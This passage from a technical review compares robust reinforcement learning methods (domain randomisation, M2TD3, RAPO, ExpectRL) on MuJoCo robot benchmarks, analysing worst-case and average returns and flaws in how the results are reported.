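$$\hat J_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i),\hat\omega_k\big)$$

for each candidate $\hat\omega_k$. The policy takes a gradient step that raises the lowest of these averages, while the corresponding candidate takes one that lowers it. The other candidates stay where they are. Since one value of $\omega$ applies to the whole batch, the adversary can't choose a different floor for each state.

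A single candidate for the worst-case value could settle at a value that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the range. The worst value can also change abruptly during training. On HalfCheetah with variable friction, Tanabe and colleagues found that the worst of ten test values alternated among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. The value used to update the policy was near 0.1 and 4.0 early in training and around 0.5 later.

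Extra candidates are useful only if they cover different parts of the range. If a candidate is too close to another, or has been the worst no more than about 5% of the time, the program replaces it with a new uniform draw. The program tracks this frequency as a moving average, in which each update has a weight of 2% after a 50-step episode but 0.1% after a 1,000-step one. An early fall therefore shifts the frequencies more quickly towards the candidate suspected of causing it.

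The same frequencies control which environments the robot trains in. For the first 100,000 steps, the program draws $\omega$ uniformly, as in DR, to train the critic on the whole range. After that, it draws from bell curves centred on the candidates, favouring the candidates that are most often the worst. The curves narrow until halfway through training. The program moves any draw outside the range to the nearest edge, so extreme values come up more often than under uniform sampling.

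This procedure only approximates the worst-case objective. The states in the batch come from many environments, so the program may evaluate a slippery floor partly on states that the robot would reach only with good grip. Concentrating the training episodes around the candidates reduces this mismatch but gives the critic less data about the rest of the range.

Zouitine and colleagues classify M2TD3 as a method for parameters that change at every step. But in the original version, the candidates don't depend on the state and the critic's target keeps $\omega$ constant, so the method fits the fixed-parameter problem better.

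### Testing the parts of M2TD3

Tanabe and colleagues tested the search on InvertedPendulum 1, where the pole's mass ranges from 1 to 31. They trained each version ten times. The table gives mean returns with standard errors:

| Version | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 577 ± 129 | 810 ± 90 |
| Five candidates (default) | 822 ± 113 | 966 ± 25 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 | 989 ± 11 |
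| Five, without replacing rarely worst candidates | 541 ± 145 | 690 ± 125 |
| Five, without replacing candidates that are close together | 907 ± 88 | 908 ± 88 |

The results suggest that using several candidates and replacing the ones that are rarely the worst both help. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the means, because the gap of 245 between one and five candidates is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The gap between one and ten candidates is clearer, at about 2.1 times its standard error. The results for five and ten candidates are too close to separate.

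Replacing candidates that are close together had no clear benefit. Without this step, the worst case and the average were almost identical, which could be because nine runs balanced every pole for the full 1,000 steps and one failed at every mass. If so, the remaining problem was an occasional failed training run rather than a weakness at particular masses.

These tests cover one task with one varying parameter. They also leave the critic's input and the way of sampling environments unchanged, so they can't show how much either contributes.

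### Why a better score doesn't isolate pessimism

When M2TD3 has a better worst case than DR, it is tempting to credit its pessimistic objective. But the two methods differ in three ways:

| | DR | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's objective | Average over environments | Estimated worst environment |
| Critic's input | State, action | State, action, $\omega$ |
| Training environments | Uniform throughout | Uniform at first, then near the worst candidates |

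Any of the three could improve the worst case, because better critic estimates and more practice in hard environments can each help even when the objective is still an average.

A cleaner comparison would change one thing at a time. For example, researchers could first give $\omega$ to DR's critic while keeping the average objective and uniform sampling. They could next add M2TD3's sampling, and then switch to the worst-case objective.

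SoftM2TD3, a variant in the same paper, has the same critic and sampling method as M2TD3, but it improves its policy against a weighted average of all five candidates instead of only the worst. M2TD3 had the higher mean worst-case return on 10 of the 19 tasks and SoftM2TD3 on the other 9, so focusing entirely on the worst candidate had no consistent advantage. SoftM2TD3 is still pessimistic, though, because it gives more weight to candidates that are often the worst.

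The comparison between RARL and M2TD3 has a similar problem. A version of M2TD3 built on DDPG had better worst-case performance than RARL on all 19 tasks, and Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to its simultaneous updates. But its critic also received $\omega$ as an input, unlike RARL's.

### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, propose a compromise between averaging and preparing for the worst. Their method, RAPO, is built on PPO and trains with a set of simulators that have different parameters. It gives simulator $k$ the weight

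$$w_k \propto \rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is its starting weight and $h_k$ is the critic's average estimate for the states it leads to. A low estimate therefore increases a simulator's weight. At $\beta = 0$ the weights stay as they were, which with equal starting weights is the same as DR, and as $\beta$ grows they concentrate on the worst simulator. For example, if three equally weighted simulators have estimates of 10, 8 and 4, the weights are about 25%, 30% and 45% at $\beta = 0.1$, and 4%, 11% and 84% at $\beta = 0.5$. RAPO chooses $\beta$ by limiting how far the weights can move from their starting values.

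It also makes the critic's targets more pessimistic. For each state and action, it samples several possible next states and uses a value between their mean and their minimum. A second network, AdvNet, predicts how close to the minimum that value should be. The pessimism applies at every step, as in the robust Bellman update, but a limit on how much it can distort the probabilities keeps it from always using the minimum.

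Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with PPO, with and without domain randomisation, on a simulated Walker. They scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO performed much like ordinary PPO. Outside that range, PPO's returns declined, though more slowly with domain randomisation, while RAPO's fell only modestly.

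In the second task, a simulated quadrotor had to carry a load on a flexible cable along a set path. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 metre cable, both twice the training maximum, and doubled the random disturbances. The comparison included EPOpt, which trains on the worst-performing fraction of sampled environments.

| Method | Error within the training range | Error in the harder test | Crashes in the harder test |
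|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with DR | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The difference in tracking error is better evidence for RAPO than the crash rates. Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes for the crash test, although 12% of 20 isn't a whole number. No crashes in 20 episodes is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%. The tracking errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, so they probably understate how poorly the methods that crashed more often performed.

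RAPO's ablation on Walker isolates the effects of its components better than the comparison between M2TD3 and DR does. Removing both the reweighting and AdvNet leaves PPO trained on uniformly sampled simulators, which is essentially DR, and this version's performance fell most steeply outside the training range. Removing either component alone also made the policy less robust. But within 10% of the default values, the full method scored about the same as the version without reweighting. These results mainly concern environments outside the training range, whereas the benchmarks that compare DR with M2TD3 test policies inside their training range.

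## What the benchmarks found: average and worst-case returns

Two studies compared DR with M2TD3 on the same simulated robots and parameter ranges. Tanabe and colleagues published the first in 2022, when they introduced M2TD3, and Zouitine and colleagues retested the hardest versions of five of the robots in 2024. DR usually had the higher average return, while M2TD3 usually had the higher worst-case return. But most of the clear worst-case differences were on Ant and InvertedPendulum, and on Hopper both methods failed in the hardest environments.

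### Two studies of the same tasks

| | Tanabe and colleagues | Zouitine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 19, with one to three varying parameters | 5, all with three varying parameters |
| Training steps | 2, 4 or 5 million for one, two or three parameters | 5 million |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 10 |
| Test environments | 10, 100 or 1,000 | Uniform grid |
| Test episodes per environment | 30 | 5 |
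| Figure after the ± sign | Standard error | Standard deviation |

Although neither study is recent, they are still the closest to a like-for-like comparison of DR and M2TD3. Both build the two methods on TD3, whereas newer benchmarks either leave out M2TD3 or build DR on a different learning algorithm. The methods still differ in their critics and in how they choose training environments.

The counts below cover 17 of the 19 tasks. The other two use narrower ranges, and DR had the higher worst-case return on both (a later section covers them). A gap between two methods counts as *clear* if it is more than twice its standard error, $\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2}$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the standard errors of the two means.

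### Average returns

Zouitine and colleagues measured these average returns over the test grid. The last column is for TD3 trained only at the default settings.

| Robot | DR | M2TD3 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,501 | 5,577 | 2,600 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,170 | 4,001 | 2,351 |
| Hopper | 1,688 | 1,193 | 733 |
| Walker | 4,611 | 4,311 | 2,965 |
| HumanoidStandup | 110,940 | 109,598 | 100,533 |

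DR has the highest average on all five robots. It clearly beats M2TD3 on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, by 35% to 54%, but its leads on Walker and HumanoidStandup are small enough to be due to chance. DR also more than doubles TD3's average on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, so drawing parameters at random is enough for a large improvement, without searching for the worst ones.

The 2022 results are less one-sided. DR had the higher average on 11 of the 17 tasks, and eight of those leads were clear. M2TD3 had the higher average on the other six, including the first two versions of both Hopper and Walker:

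| Task | DR | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper 1 | 2,570 ± 150 | 2,680 ± 110 |
| Hopper 2 | 1,890 ± 80 | 2,510 ± 70 |
| Hopper 3 | 1,500 ± 70 | 850 ± 70 |
| Walker 1 | 3,590 ± 260 | 3,700 ± 310 |
| Walker 2 | 4,540 ± 310 | 4,720 ± 120 |
| Walker 3 | 4,480 ± 160 | 4,270 ± 210 |

M2TD3 had a higher average than DR on six tasks, but the lead was clear only on Hopper 2, where it was 620 points, or 33%. DR optimises the average and M2TD3 does not, so this result shows that DR's training missed a policy that was much better by DR's own objective. On Hopper 3, where thigh mass also varies, M2TD3 was 650 points behind.

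### Worst-case returns

Both studies tested the three-parameter tasks, so their worst-case returns can be set side by side:

| Task | DR, 2022 | M2TD3, 2022 | DR, 2024 | M2TD3, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 3 | −320 | 100 | 20 | 2,323 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1,090 | 930 | 2,211 | 2,032 |
| Hopper 3 | 210 | 284 | 245 | 274 |
| Walker 3 | 1,320 | 1,940 | 1,318 | 2,214 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 54,100 | 62,000 | 64,887 | 71,901 |

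M2TD3 is ahead on every robot except HalfCheetah in both studies. In the 2024 results, though, the gap is clear only on Ant. The gap on Walker is 1.8 times its standard error, and the 29-point gap on Hopper is less than half its standard error.

The Hopper and Walker figures agree well between the studies, but the Ant figures do not, possibly because the two teams used different versions of the Ant task. M2TD3 itself probably isn't the reason, because Zouitine and colleagues used the original code. Plain TD3 also averaged far more on Ant in the later study (2,600 over the grid, compared with 316), while its averages on HalfCheetah, Walker and HumanoidStandup were similar in both.

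M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than DR on 13 of the 17 tasks in the 2022 study. Its lead was clear on seven of them: all three Ant tasks, both InvertedPendulum tasks, HalfCheetah 2 and (only just) Hopper 2. DR led on the other four tasks, but not clearly on any of them.

Varying more parameters lowered DR's worst-case return much more than its average. On HalfCheetah, the average fell from 5,930 with one varying parameter to 5,540 with three, while the worst case fell from 3,190 to 1,090. On HumanoidStandup, the average fell by 7% and the worst case by 44%. One would expect this if the hardest environments are rare combinations of extreme values. M2TD3 trains against the worst parameters, but its worst case on HalfCheetah also fell, from 3,140 to 930.

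#### Low scores for every method on Hopper

On the three wide-range Hopper tasks, the highest mean worst-case return was 621, for M2TD3 on Hopper 1. A policy that only balanced on the spot for the whole episode would score about 1,000, because Hopper earns 1 point per step for staying upright. Either no single policy can keep every Hopper variant upright, or a much safer policy exists and none of the methods found it.

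DR's worst-case return on Hopper 1 was 528, with an unusually large standard error of 255, compared with 15 on Hopper 2 and 35 on Hopper 3. Nine runs with a worst case near 270 and one near 2,800 would produce that result. The 255 could be a misprint, but if it is correct, one DR policy probably ran well at all ten friction values, and the other nine runs failed because of training.

### InvertedPendulum: 918 on average and 57 at worst

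InvertedPendulum has the clearest failures under DR, and its returns are easy to interpret because each point is one step with the pole upright, up to 1,000. Tanabe and colleagues report these means and standard errors:

| | DR average | DR worst | M2TD3 average | M2TD3 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum 1 (pole mass) | 932 ± 11 | 318 ± 110 | 966 ± 25 | 822 ± 113 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 (pole and cart mass) | 918 ± 7 | 57 ± 2 | 613 ± 142 | 356 ± 132 |

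In the first row, nearly all of DR's lost steps came from one pole mass. An average of 932 over ten pole masses is a total of 9,320 steps. Subtracting the worst environment's 318 leaves 9,002 for the other nine, or 1,000 each after rounding, so DR's policies balanced those nine poles perfectly. The researchers' plots show that DR did badly at low pole masses. The lightest pole on the grid has a mass of 1 and the next a mass of about 4.3, so the failures cover at most about a ninth of the range.

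In the second row, an average of 918 means that a typical DR policy lost 8,200 steps over 100 environments. An environment where the pole falls at step 57 accounts for 943 of those, so at most eight environments can have been that bad. The standard error of 2 implies that the worst-case returns of the ten DR policies had a standard deviation of only about six steps, so all ten failed at nearly the same time. Retraining with another random seed would probably not have helped.

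M2TD3's results varied far more between runs than DR's. Since returns must lie between 0 and 1,000, the means and standard errors limit what the individual policies could have scored. At least one of the ten must have kept the pole up for about 800 steps in its worst environment, so a single policy can do far better than DR's 57. But at least one other must have averaged less than 150 steps over the whole grid, far below any likely DR run.

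The better method therefore depends on how many policies an engineer can train and test. A single DR run produces a policy that works in most environments and predictably fails in a few. If the engineer can run M2TD3 ten times and test the resulting policies in a simulator, there is a good chance that one will work across almost the whole range of environments.

### Does instability explain where DR does badly?

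The linear examples suggested that a single policy would struggle most to cover a wide range of parameters on robots that need constant balancing. If averaging over that range makes this worse, DR should fall furthest behind M2TD3 on InvertedPendulum, Hopper and Walker. The table gives DR's worst-case return as a percentage of M2TD3's, with the 2022 results ordered by number of varying parameters.

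| Robot | Needs constant balancing | Falling or leaving height limits ends the episode | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Yes | Yes | 39%, 16% | Not tested |
| Hopper | Yes | Yes | 85%, 88%, 74% | 90% |
| Walker | Yes | Yes | 77%, 74%, 68% | 60% |
| Ant | No, when standing | Yes | 91%, 40%, below zero | 1% |
| HalfCheetah | No, when standing | No | 102%, 81%, 117% | 109% |
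| HumanoidStandup | Once upright | No | 104%, 112%, 87% | 90% |

InvertedPendulum fits the prediction well, and Walker probably does too. None of Walker's four gaps is clear on its own, but all four go in the same direction and come from separately trained policies, so chance is a less likely explanation. HalfCheetah also fits, because it is stable and DR has no consistent deficit there. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so well balanced, even at unusual masses and frictions, that training for the worst case adds little.

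DR fails on Hopper, which is unstable, but M2TD3 fails almost as badly, so averaging can't be the main cause of DR's failure there. On Hopper 1, the worst-case return is 21% of the average return for DR and 23% for M2TD3.

Ant is the strongest evidence against the prediction. It can stand without active balancing, yet it has by far the largest deficit in the 2024 results, where DR's worst case was 20 points against 2,323. RARL also clearly beat DR there, with a worst case of 960. In the 2022 results, DR's worst case was 91% of M2TD3's when only torso mass varied, but 40% when the mass of the front left leg varied too. That leg's mass can rise from its default of 0.04 to 3.0, or 75 times as much, which makes the robot very lopsided. Lopsidedness therefore looks like a better explanation for the deficit than instability, although neither study tested it.

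The worst-case results track whether an episode can end early more closely than whether the task is unstable. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on all 11 of the 2022 tasks where an episode can end early, but on only two of the six where it can't. However, these tasks share only six robots. Early endings also may not explain Ant's low scores, because its negative returns suggest long episodes of bad movement.

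In the 2022 study, the researchers also tested each trained policy against external forces, using new adversaries trained to push it as harmfully as possible. M2TD3 had a higher mean worst-case return than DR on Hopper, Walker, InvertedPendulum and a swimming robot, but a lower one on HalfCheetah. There were only five policies per method, and no gap was more than about 1.1 times its standard error, so the results add little beyond another weak sign that HalfCheetah is different.

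### Problems in how the results are reported

#### Standard errors and standard deviations

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations in one study and standard errors in the other. A standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, while a standard error measures the uncertainty in their mean. With ten runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by about 3.2.

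DR's worst-case return on Walker 3 is 1,320 ± 340 in the first study and 1,318 ± 778 in the second. The ± figure is a standard error in the first study and a standard deviation in the second, where the standard error is 246. The runs in the first study varied more, with a standard deviation of about 1,075.

On Walker, the 2024 intervals overlap, running from 541 to 2,096 for DR and from 884 to 3,544 for M2TD3. A single DR run could therefore easily beat a single M2TD3 run, but the overlap doesn't show that the two methods have the same mean. Comparing the means requires the standard errors.

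#### Scores scaled by M2TD3

In their main tables, Zouitine and colleagues rescale each return $v$ so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1:

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\right|}.$$

The worst-case raw returns on Hopper are 274 for M2TD3 and 245 for DR, from policies that probably fall within the first tenth or so of the episode. On this scale, those returns become scores of 1.00 and 0.86, which make both methods look successful.

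The scale can also magnify small differences. On HumanoidStandup, DR's raw worst-case return is 90% of M2TD3's, but its rescaled score is 0.04 because TD3 had already reached 64,577 and M2TD3 improved on that by only 7,324. The formula divides by this improvement, which has a standard error of about 9,300 and so could plausibly be zero. The score still counts as much as each of the other four in DR's overall worst-case score of 0.52.

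Fixed reference points avoid both problems. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent library and benchmark, sets 0 at the return of a random policy and 100 at that of an expert. For Hopper, those returns are −20 and 3,234. On that scale, the worst-case returns on Hopper would be about 9 for M2TD3 and 8 for DR.

#### Sentences that contradict the tables

According to the text of the 2024 paper, DR beats RARL in the worst case "except for HalfCheetah, Hopper, and Walker". The paper's own table has the opposite result:

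| Rescaled worst-case score | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

DR is ahead on exactly the three robots that the sentence lists as exceptions. The raw returns agree with the table, so the mistake is probably in the wording. The discussion of averages has a smaller mistake. It lists HumanoidStandup as the only robot on which RARL beats TD3, but RARL also beats TD3 on Ant, by 4,651 to 2,600.

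#### The lowest of many noisy measurements

A worst-case score is the lowest of many measured means, so it tends to be too low. Suppose a policy's true mean return is the same in all 1,000 environments, and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 100. With 30 episodes per environment, the lowest measured mean would typically be about 60 points below the true mean. With five episodes, it would be about 145 points below. The bias is larger for policies with more variable returns, so it can also affect how policies rank. Running new episodes in the environment that came out worst, and reporting only the new episodes, would remove the bias.

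### Newer results on the same robots

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) proposed training a policy on artificial low-return trajectories from a generative model. They compared this method with M2TD3 and DR on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker, InvertedPendulum and a robot arm, with masses, friction, gravity or motor strength changed at test time. Their method generally matched or beat both.

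The comparison between DR and M2TD3 is less useful, because DR was built on PPO and M2TD3 on TD3. Their returns at default settings also differ from the earlier studies:

| Default settings | DR with PPO | M2TD3 | PPO without DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,316 ± 482 | 362 ± 14 | 2,999 ± 432 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,429 ± 559 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,408 ± 546 |
| Walker | 2,385 ± 589 | 2,948 ± 599 | 1,894 ± 349 |
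| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 635 ± 192 | 1,000 ± 0 |

M2TD3 scored 362 on an unmodified Hopper, which is surprisingly low given that it averaged 2,680 over the whole friction range of Hopper 1 in 2022. Foffano and colleagues trained for 1.5 million steps instead of 2 to 5 million, which may be part of the reason. They also say that all the methods trained with fixed default physics, which can't be literally true of DR. The table is therefore weak evidence about either objective, although M2TD3's inconsistent results on InvertedPendulum match the earlier ones.

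The October 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues is much larger, with 17 robust methods (not including M2TD3) and 273 test conditions. Each method had five training runs and 20 test episodes per condition. DR built on SAC scored highest of the online methods (those that learn by interacting with a simulator) in a set of Hopper tests that changed the robot's physics, for example by weakening its motors or pushing its torso.

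On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10% either way during training, while the benchmark's main tests changed them by up to 40%. Most of those tests therefore measured how well the policy performed outside its training range, whereas the 2022 and 2024 studies tested policies inside theirs. The published scores are averages over conditions, so a few very poor results could go unnoticed.

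In another of the benchmark's tests, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints too much. In conditions outside the training range, DR built on PPO and SPiDR, a method that also trains for safety, both had a 99.6% success rate. But SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and DR in none. The limit wasn't part of DR's objective, so training didn't penalise exceeding it.

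### Disturbances beyond mass and friction

A real robot also has noisy sensors and imperfect motors, and conditions can change while it is running. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark for this wider range of problems. It has more than 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of several agents, and it can disturb each part of the loop between policy and environment:

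| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed state or reward | Sensor noise |
| Action | A motor that doesn't carry out the command exactly |
| Environment | A longer torso, stronger wind or an extra robot arm that gets in the way |

The disturbances can be random or chosen by an adversary, and the environment can also change in a predetermined way. Disturbances can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals, and either throughout training or only in the final test. The tests that compare DR with M2TD3 cover only a few of these possibilities. They change a few physical parameters between episodes and keep them fixed within each episode.

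One experiment used a large language model as the adversary. The model received the task description, current state and reward, and returned a false state for the policy to act on. This lowered PPO's return on Ant more than random noise of a similar size did, and attacks every 100 steps lowered the return more than attacks every 500. In other tests, random noise in the state or action lowered the returns of standard algorithms on HalfCheetah, especially if they had trained without noise.

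Gu and colleagues tested neither DR nor M2TD3, so their results don't show how far DR's robustness extends. Chen and colleagues partly answer this with tests on Hopper. DR scored highest among the online methods when sensing and action were delayed, even though it had trained without delays. For noisy observations and altered actions, ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies the policy's observations, did best. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps and trained for about five million steps, compared with one million for DR, so its lead may not come from the adversary alone.

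### What a fair comparison needs

*ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which AI coding agents design controllers, uses public TD3 policies as its references at default settings. These earn 3,532 on Hopper and 4,701 on Walker. For the robustness tests, the team trained new reference policies using SAC with DR, but only one for each robot. In the 2024 study, the worst-case returns of DR runs on Walker had a standard deviation of 778, so another training run could have produced a very different reference score.

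The training ranges need to match as well. If DR trains on variations of 10% and another method trains on 40%, a test at 40% mostly measures the difference in training data. Tests outside the training range are still useful, but they measure something different and should be scored separately. Hamed and colleagues also found that widening DR's range could lower returns.

Training length can be hard to equalise when the learning algorithms differ. Chen and colleagues trained PPO for two million steps on Walker and SAC for one million, but PPO still finished in half the time (0.8 hours versus 1.6). If both methods use the same algorithm, as DR and M2TD3 can, an equal number of steps is a reasonable standard. Results from several points in training would still help, because the methods learn at different speeds. In the 2022 study, M2TD3 often had better worst-case performance than DR early in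 training, even when the final results were close.

In the 2024 study, DR used the TD3 settings, with batches of 256 transitions, while M2TD3 kept its original batches of 100. Each update of DR's critics therefore used more than twice as much data, which may have helped DR. Tanabe and colleagues used batches of 100 for both. In a fair test, each method would get the same number of trials to find good settings, and the final scores would come from newly trained policies.

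Ten runs are often too few to compare methods on worst-case returns. If the 2024 results for Walker reflect the true means and spreads, a study would need about 23 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting the 29-point difference on Hopper would take more than 400 runs per method, and a difference that small would hardly matter to anyone choosing a method.

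The most useful addition would be the return of every trained policy in every test environment. Averages and minimums can't show whether DR fails in one environment or eight, or whether different runs fail in the same place. Tanabe and colleagues plot average returns across the grid for the tasks with one or two parameters, and these plots show that DR fails on InvertedPendulum 1 when the pole is light. Separate results for each run would also show whether a low mean comes from ten mediocre policies or a mix of good and failed ones.

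## When pessimistic training also raises the average

DR maximises the average, so if training worked perfectly, no method whose policy receives the same inputs could have a higher average. But M2TD3 beat DR's average by 33% on Hopper 2, and two methods from 2024 beat it on other tasks. Some of DR's failures must therefore come from its training rather than its objective.

### Objective failures and training failures

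An *objective failure* occurs when the policy with the best average still fails in some environments. Policy A in the earlier example fails this way, because switching to policy B would lower the average. A *training failure* occurs when a policy with a higher average exists but training doesn't find it. There may also be environments that no policy can handle.

One policy with a higher average is enough to demonstrate a training failure. If $\pi'$ receives the same inputs as DR's policy and $J_{\text{avg}}(\pi') > J_{\text{avg}}(\pi_{\text{DR}})$, then DR did not maximise its own average objective, however $\pi'$ was trained. Objective failures are harder to demonstrate, because a policy with a higher $J_{\text{avg}}$ might exist even if no tested method has found it.

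On InvertedPendulum 1, DR fails when the pole is light. In tests by Tanabe and colleagues, DR averaged 932 steps, while the version of M2TD3 with ten candidates averaged 989 over its ten runs, so at least one of those runs averaged 989 or more. A policy that balances both light and heavy poles would have had a higher average than DR did, so DR's poor performance on light poles looks like a training failure.

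Discounting complicates the argument, because the methods train on discounted returns and researchers report undiscounted ones. If every step earns the same reward, a fall at step 318 (DR's mean worst case on this task) reduces the undiscounted return by 68%, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it reduces the discounted return from the start of the episode by only about 4%. A policy with a lower reported average could therefore have a slightly higher discounted average. This matters much less on HalfCheetah, where a faster steady run scores higher by either measure.

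### How ExpectRL makes a critic pessimistic

Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called ExpectRL. It replaces TD3's two critics with one, which estimates an *expectile* of the targets instead of their mean. For a random quantity $X$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the $\alpha$-expectile is

$$m_\alpha(X) = \arg\min_m \; \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,(X-m)_+^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(m-X)_+^2\right],$$

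where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 1/2$ this is the ordinary mean. At lower values, outcomes below $m$ cost more than outcomes above it, so the best $m$ moves down. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[(X-m)_+\right] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(m-X)_+\right].$$

Suppose a policy earns 3,000 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the condition is $0.2 \times 0.9 \times (3{,}000 - m) = 0.8 \times 0.1 \times m$, so $m \approx 2{,}077$.

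| $\alpha$ | Expectile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,700 |
| 0.4 | 2,571 |
| 0.3 | 2,382 |
| 0.2 | 2,077 |

The critic's loss depends on $u = y - Q(s,a)$, the target minus the current estimate. The loss is $\alpha u^2$ when $u$ is positive and $(1-\alpha)u^2$ when it is negative. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a target 10 points below the estimate adds four times as much to the loss as one 10 points above it, which pulls the estimate down. The paper's loss formula uses $Q - y$ instead, which would make the critic optimistic for $\alpha$ below 1/2, but its definition of the expectile implies the order used here.

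The $\alpha$-expectile is also a limited worst case. It is the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, if the factor applied to one outcome's weight can be at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the factor applied to another's. In the example, the adversary multiplies the failure's weight by four, which raises its share from 10% to about 31% and lowers the mean to 2,077. Clavier and colleagues prove that repeated expectile updates converge to the policy's value against an adversary that reweights the possible next states in this way. The critic gets this pessimism from its loss alone, without a search for bad parameter values.

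The adversary can reweight the next states at every step, so the pessimism compounds. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of falling at each of two steps, and the return is 3,000 if it survives both and 0 otherwise. The mean return is 2,430 and the 0.2-expectile of the final return is about 1,548. A critic that takes the 0.2-expectile at each step instead estimates about 1,438.

### What changes when the buffer mixes environments

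MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so in a single environment the same action from the same state always leads to the same next state. With a perfect critic, there would then be no spread of outcomes for pessimistic training to act on. In practice, TD3's target noise and errors in the critic still create some spread. DR adds more, because the same action can lead to different next states on different floors.

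In the earlier example of the leaning Hopper, the strong push returned 200 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery one, while the gentle push returned 80 on both. An ordinary critic's value for the strong push is 100. The expectile of its two returns is $200\alpha$, which is 60 at $\alpha = 0.3$, so the policy would choose the gentle push. The two pushes have equal value at $\alpha = 0.4$.

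The theorem no longer describes this training exactly. In Clavier and colleagues' objective for the combined method, each $\omega$ has its own pessimistic value, and DR averages these values. But the critic in their loss doesn't receive $\omega$, so it takes one expectile over a mixture of environments. Its estimates are therefore pessimistic partly about which floor the robot is on, and the assumed floor can change at every step, as in the robust Bellman update.

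Choosing the gentle push also lowers the true average, from 100 to 80. If training worked perfectly, the expectile loss could only lower the average or leave it unchanged, so any increase has to come from better training.

### DR with and without the expectile loss

Clavier and colleagues combined ExpectRL with DR and tested it on 15 of the tasks from 2022. Neither the policy's input nor the uniform sampling changed. These are the results on Hopper and Walker:

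| Task | DR average | DR + ExpectRL average | DR worst | DR + ExpectRL worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper 1 | 2,570 | 2,580 | 528 | 640 |
| Hopper 2 | 1,890 | 2,530 | 468 | 550 |
| Hopper 3 | 1,500 | 2,210 | 210 | 390 |
| Walker 1 | 3,590 | 3,770 | 2,190 | 3,410 |
| Walker 2 | 4,540 | 4,750 | 2,310 | 2,740 |
| Walker 3 | 4,480 | 4,390 | 1,320 | 1,140 |

The expectile loss raised the average by 34% on Hopper 2 and 47% on Hopper 3. The differences in average on Walker could be due to chance, but the worst case on Walker 1 clearly improved. Across the 15 tasks, the combined method had a higher average than DR on eight and a higher worst case on ten. DR had the higher average on all the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks.

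Clavier and colleagues suggest that Hopper, Walker 1 and 2, and HumanoidStandup are unstable, and that catastrophic failures on these tasks lower the mean. This may explain where the extra points come from, but it doesn't explain why training with DR didn't gain them, since DR's objective already includes every point lost to a fall.

DR's failures on Hopper 2 also can't be rare. As a rough guide, suppose every environment returns either 3,000 or the method's worst-case score. DR's average then implies failure in about 44% of the grid, compared with 19% for the combined method. Real returns vary more smoothly, but the worst environment is only one of 100 grid points and improved by only 82 points, so nearly all of the gain in the average must come from the other 99. Slightly more speed elsewhere could make up for failing in 1% of environments, but that trade-off doesn't explain why DR's average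 is 640 points lower.

#### How far to trust the comparison

The 2024 paper appears to reprint its DR and M2TD3 scores from Tanabe and colleagues' 2022 paper. The scores match apart from rounding, some wrongly scaled error figures and a lower worst case for M2TD3 on Walker 3. Its new runs used larger networks, a critic learning rate ten times as high and a smaller replay buffer, so the expectile loss may not explain the whole difference.

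Clavier and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for each task, choosing from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The best value for the average was always 0.3 or 0.4, but the best value for the worst case was sometimes lower. The two values differed on seven tasks, so the average and worst case in one row may come from different policies.

Choosing the best of four noisy results also inflates the score. If all four settings were equally good, the best score would exceed their true mean by about one standard error on average, or up to about 230 points on Hopper 2. This is much less than the 640-point gap on Hopper 2, but the same effect could explain the whole difference on Walker 2.

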